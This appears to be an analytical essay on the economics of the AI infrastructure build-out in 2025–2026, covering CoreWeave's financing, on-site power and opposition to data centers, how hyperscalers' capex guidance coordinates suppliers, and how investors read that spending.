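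Magnetar was on both sides of this arrangement. Hobart pointed out that Magnetar appears more often than Nvidia in CoreWeave's prospectus, and that the fund likes to bet on the relative timing or volatility of different things. He suggested it might be betting that AI is "both a really big deal and somewhat overhyped", though he cautioned that such motives are hard to infer from outside. According to TBPN Digest's *CoreWeave IPO* (2025), Magnetar's $850 million stake was worth $4.3 billion when CoreWeave went public in March 2025, and the fund had protected itself with put options, which gain value when a price falls. Lockwood adds that Magnetar also paid CoreWeave to provide computing to companies in Magnetar's portfolio.

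Hobart's reading fits these positions. The loans can be repaid even if the chips are worthless after five years, the shares gain if AI is important, and the options pay out in a crash. But any careful fund might use options to insure a stake that had grown fivefold, whatever it thought of AI. Magnetar's later selling is weak evidence too. AllMind's *Magnetar Financial sells CoreWeave (CRWV) stock worth $309 million* reports a sale in April 2026 at about three times the offering price, but the shares sold equaled only about 2 percent of the stake Magnetar held at the offering.

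By the autumn, bond buyers were demanding high interest for the risk that the contracts don't cover. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7 percent interest on 96 percent of its debt because its customers have top credit ratings, while buyers of its plain bonds want 15 to 16 percent. At 15 percent, $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years has to earn about $30 billion a year, compared with $24 billion at 7 percent. If the equipment lasted only three years, it would have to earn $38 billion a year even at 7 percent.

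### Power plants and local opposition

Hobart was right that turbine makers have the upper hand. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that the large, efficient gas turbines best suited to constant use have long lead times and are mostly unavailable. A grid connection can take up to seven years. In February 2026, Energy Central reported that developers of 56 gigawatts of data centers, about 30 percent of the American total, were building their own power supplies, using equipment such as truck-mounted generators and old cruise-ship engines. The largest companies are doing the same. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that Microsoft had signed for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power so far that year, and Google was installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus.

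It is less certain that this equipment would supply cheap power after a bust. A contract protects the seller only if the buyer can still pay, and SemiAnalysis has warned that turbine orders may be at a temporary peak. A plant with no grid connection also can't sell to the other buyers that Hobart counted on in his essay about a bust, though it could still power the old chips on its own site.

Fuel is another difficulty, because about 75 percent of the new on-site capacity burns fossil fuels. A buyer could get a bankrupt company's gas plant for almost nothing but would still have to pay for the gas. Ben Thompson hoped that bankruptcies would eliminate the cost of building new plants, and thought this would be most valuable for solar and nuclear power, which cost little to run once built.

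Many communities don't want the data centers. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints. On-site gas plants may ease the worry about bills, but they bring the pollution closer to residents.

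Developers can go where projects are easier to build. When Tennessee couldn't supply enough power in time, Elon Musk's xAI built a gigawatt-scale power plant across the border in Mississippi, as SemiAnalysis recounts, and many large projects are going to Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get. But if the opposition spreads, sites that already have permits and power will become more valuable. That would benefit their owners and could keep rents high, but it would also give the owners more reason to replace old chips early, even if the chips still worked and cost little to run.

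## What announced spending plans reveal

Companies that make chips or gas turbines have to decide how much to build years before they can sell it. The hyperscalers' capital spending forecasts are one of the few public signs of future demand. In a November 2025 essay for The Economist, Hobart argued that signals like this are what make bubbles useful.

### Why suppliers expand together

Hobart's argument is about complements, products that are worth more when somebody else builds another product. Turbines power the grid, the grid powers the chips, and the chips run the models. If TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, doubts that AI is important, it will build too few factories, Nvidia will have too few chips to sell, and the next models will be worse. If TSMC builds the factories and the labs then stop buying, it will lose a lot of money.

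Suppose computing requires a chip factory, a chip designer, a data-center builder and a power company, and each can support 100 units of output. If only the chip factory doubles its capacity, output stays at 100 and half the factory sits idle. Output stays at 100 even if three of the four double, and reaches 200 only if all four do.

Each supplier therefore has to guess what the other three will do. Suppose doubling costs a supplier $100 million and brings in $150 million if everyone else doubles too, but nothing if anyone holds back. The supplier should expand only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will. If it gives each of them an 80 percent chance, independently, the chance that all three expand is 51 percent, so it should wait. At 90 percent each, the chance is 73 percent, so it should build. Because every supplier makes the same calculation, a modest rise in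 confidence can double the industry's output.

In a bubble, according to Hobart, high share prices and large announcements provide that confidence. He wrote that when Meta raises its planned capex, it is telling coders, lawyers and other users to prepare for smarter models. As they prepare, they create the demand that justifies the spending. Electrification worked similarly. Appliance makers bet that utilities would connect more homes, and utilities bet that appliance makers would sell those homes products that used electricity.

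Hobart accepts that one side or the other will overshoot. Guidance is also a weak promise, since a company can lower it three months later, and some suppliers are hard to persuade. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson described his concern about TSMC's "conservative approach to CapEx". In the example above, one cautious supplier can hold output at 100. If buyers want 200, they bid up the price of that supplier's product, and the industry spends more for the same output.

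There were signs of this coordination in 2026. Klein found that most of the extra spending was going to six companies that make chips and networking equipment, including TSMC, Nvidia and the memory maker Micron. Tight supplies of graphics processors and memory were leading companies further up the supply chain to invest more. But they were responding to a shortage, whereas in Hobart's account suppliers build before one occurs. There is less sign of coordination among users. American business investment in software was still growing at its pace from before ChatGPT, though this measure would miss AI subscriptions that companies may record as running expenses.

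Two editions of Hobart's The Diff mention capex or neoclouds in their titles: *Capex Questions* (November 14, 2025) and *In the Future, Every AI Lab is a Neocloud for Fifteen Minutes* (July 2, 2026). Non-subscribers can read only the title, the date and a list of shorter items in each. His clearest publicly available statements on the subject are therefore the Economist essay and the TBPN interview, both from before the 2026 results.

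### Four reasons to raise guidance

Hobart treats higher spending guidance as a sign that smarter models are coming. A company may well raise its guidance because it expects them, but it may also do so because it fears falling behind, has customers' orders to fill, or is paying more for the same parts.

Meta has no large cloud business, so it mostly builds for itself. Its January guidance, quoted in Platformonomics (2026), attributed the growth in spending to both Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops its AI models, and its "core business". Meta also said that demand for computing across the company had grown even faster than supply. An advertising company can use a lot of chips to choose which posts and ads people see, whether or not it expects a breakthrough in AI, so even Meta's spending isn't clear evidence that it believes one is coming.

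A strong belief in AI does not always lead to the highest possible spending, either. *AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay on the hyperscalers' budgets, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, there was "no hedge on Earth" that could save him from bankruptcy. Amodei expects more from AI than almost anyone, but his company could still be ruined if he is right about the technology and the revenue comes a year later than he forecast.

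In 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, gave an early account of the fear of falling behind. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he asks readers to imagine controlling the world's only AI company, knowing that AI will matter as much as the internet. Cahn thinks the owner would move slowly, waiting for some revenue, seeing how the cooling systems performed and building power plants in the right places. Someone who expects fast progress has even more reason to wait, because new models and chips may soon make today's data centers outdated. He concludes that competition explains much of the hurry. When Microsoft spends more, Amazon has to respond, and a company that doesn't secure land and power now may lose them to a rival.

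A company can have good reason to join such a race without much belief in AI. Suppose matching a rival's spending would waste $50 billion if the extra capacity proved useless, while failing to match it would cost $300 billion if the capacity proved decisive. The company should match its rival if it thinks the chance that the capacity will prove decisive is more than one in seven. Its spending guidance would be the same whether it put that chance at 20 percent or 90 percent.

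Hobart's own description of technology executives supports Cahn. He told TBPN that they are far more obsessed than outsiders think with the possibility of their companies becoming irrelevant in six months. He offered this as a reason not to worry much about their borrowing, but that fear also gives them a motive to spend heavily on a technology they are unsure about.

Signed contracts are easier to check than announced plans. *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, an analysis of results for the first quarter of 2026, distinguishes between building to fill signed contracts and building on an expectation of future demand. Google Cloud had a backlog of $460 billion in orders, almost six years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Microsoft and Amazon also had large cloud businesses with customers waiting, while Meta had to ask investors to trust its plans.

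A backlog shows what customers expect, though, and some of the largest customers are AI labs that the hyperscalers partly own. According to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend* (2026), Alphabet recorded $36.8 billion of investment gains in the first quarter, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had risen in value. That was slightly more than its capex for the quarter. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake. If Anthropic's models stopped selling, Alphabet and Amazon could lose both orders and investment gains.

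Such a stake also makes it harder to tell which models Alphabet is betting on. Stratechery's *Earnings and Learnings* said Google's summer results seemed to confirm "the Anthropic hedge". Alphabet makes its own Gemini models, but it also sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so it can profit if Claude beats Gemini.

The last reason, higher component prices, has nothing to do with expectations for AI models. Microsoft said in April that these higher prices accounted for about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capex. About 13 percent of the budget would therefore cover price increases without buying any more equipment. An investor who attributed the whole increase in capex to growing confidence in AI would overlook the part caused by the memory chip shortage.

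Cuts are just as hard to interpret. Microsoft's reduction in October, for example, was due to late deliveries. A larger fall in spending could even be a sign of success. The Diff's *Routers, Apps, AGI*, from October 2025, predicted that the build-out would take up an unsustainable share of GDP for a while, then shrink as other businesses found uses for cheap AI. It compared this to the car industry, which was once so large that Ford's pause to replace the Model T caused a brief recession in 1927. Carmaking is still a big business, but businesses that people drive to now make up far more of the economy.

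### How investors read the same spending

Alphabet's shares rose 10 percent in April after it raised its capex budget to as much as $190 billion, while Meta's fell 9 percent on similar news. ARPU's *Hyperscaler vs. Hyperscaler* says this is because Alphabet rents many of its machines to paying customers, while Meta keeps its machines for itself. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* gives much the same explanation, calling the difference "receipts".

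By October, contracts were no longer enough to reassure investors. Meta's shares were down 3 percent before trading opened on October 22, and the loss grew to 7 percent during the day. In *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, Moadel (2026) attributed the early drop to the company's spending plans. A week later Alphabet reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its shares fell further than Meta's had. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) cites intraday estimates of a $480 billion to $511 billion loss in market value.

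Alphabet had changed how it paid for its data centers. Its free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, at minus $5.9 billion, and fell to minus $9.1 billion in the third. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that the company raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. The analyst Luke Lango told clients that Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem and no shortage of demand.

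*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Alphabet's capex came to 121 percent of operating cash flow in the third quarter. But changes in working capital, such as unsold inventory and unpaid customer bills, used up $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion positive. Part of that money should come back as Alphabet sells its inventory of AI chips and customers pay their bills.

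The pressure will increase before it eases. To meet its guidance, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 23 percent more than in the third. Gerut puts the expected total for 2027 at $300 billion.

Hobart had said he wasn't very worried about leverage in the AI boom. The June share sale partly supports his view, since selling shares is the safer kind of financing that he and Huber associate with inflection bubbles. In the third quarter, however, Alphabet raised more than twice as much from notes as from new shares.

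The fall in Alphabet's shares is also poor evidence of what investors think about AI spending alone. Search revenue grew 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts had expected and down from 19 percent in the first quarter. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said Google Cloud had done its job and that the problem was "everything else". Some investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. If they were right, stronger models could make Alphabet's cloud business more valuable and its search business less valuable, and the share price would reflect both effects.

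### Better models without more chips

Hobart's inference also depends on a close link between spending and the quality of models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reasons to doubt that link in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that the growth in models' capabilities in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations.

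Performing 10^26 operations would take only a small part of these budgets. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, the work would take about 69 million chip-hours. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $190 million, less than half of one percent of Alphabet's third-quarter capex. The estimate leaves out failed runs and the many experiments that precede a successful one, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with a hyperscaler's budget.

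Most of the new capacity must therefore have other uses, chiefly inference and research. A company that spends heavily on inference expects more people to use AI, or current users to use it more. Either could happen with today's models. Conversely, a lab that finds a better training method can expect a much stronger model next year without raising its budget.

Spending still has some connection to progress, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that doubles its research computing probably hopes for better models. But capex guidance doesn't separate research from inference or from the computing a company rents to others, so an outsider can't tell how much of the increase is for research.

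### When labs build and builders rent

The distinction between AI labs and the companies that supply their computing is also disappearing. In January, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, an initiative to build Meta's AI infrastructure. Goldman (2026) called it a "costly new path" in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*. By early July, Bloomberg was reporting that Meta might rent out computing. Shares in CoreWeave and other neoclouds fell sharply, and investors began to ask whether Meta had built too much.

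In *Meta Compute*, a SemiAnalysis report, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) thought the worry about overcapacity was mistaken. Meta had signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of capacity in six months, and they expected its capex in 2027 to be "shockingly high". The contracts were for cloud computing and space in other companies' data centers, so other companies' capex will include much of the construction cost. Meta's guidance therefore understates how much computing it plans to use. Alphabet also has large obligations beyond its yearly budget. Its third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

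Stonepeak's *The Adolescence of AI* took the Meta news as a sign of discipline. It argued that Meta might never have the best model but could still earn a return on its data centers, much as SpaceX does by leasing space in its Colossus data center to Anthropic. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and has an interest in reassuring other potential investors, but its point about incentives is sound. A company that can rent out spare capacity loses less if its own models disappoint, so it can reasonably build more than its confidence in those models alone would justify. Hobart told TBPN that the world probably doesn't need 50 general-purpose models close to the frontier. If he is right, several companies will need other uses for the machines they bought to compete at the frontier.

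Renting out capacity only partly hedges against a company's models failing, because other companies may also have spare chips. If demand for AI fell generally, Meta would have to compete with the neoclouds for customers. The option is worth most when one lab falls behind while the others keep growing.

AI labs that used to rent computing capacity are starting to build their own. Klein counts Anthropic and OpenAI as two more hyperscalers that are not yet publicly traded. Both still use more computing than they supply. Anthropic told prospective investors that it wanted to depend less on cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It plans to lease buildings long term, buy some of the equipment and pay contractors to run the sites, and it has arranged for dedicated power plants. It expects its capital expenditure to increase significantly.

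Data centers built by Anthropic could add to total spending or merely move it from one company to another. If Anthropic buys $10 billion of servers that Google would otherwise have bought and rented to it, Google's capex falls by $10 billion and the industry's stays the same. Google would have cut its guidance because Anthropic's demand for AI had grown so large that it wanted its own data centers. If Anthropic builds its own sites and keeps renting everything it rents now, total spending rises, but none of the increase appears in the four companies' guidance.
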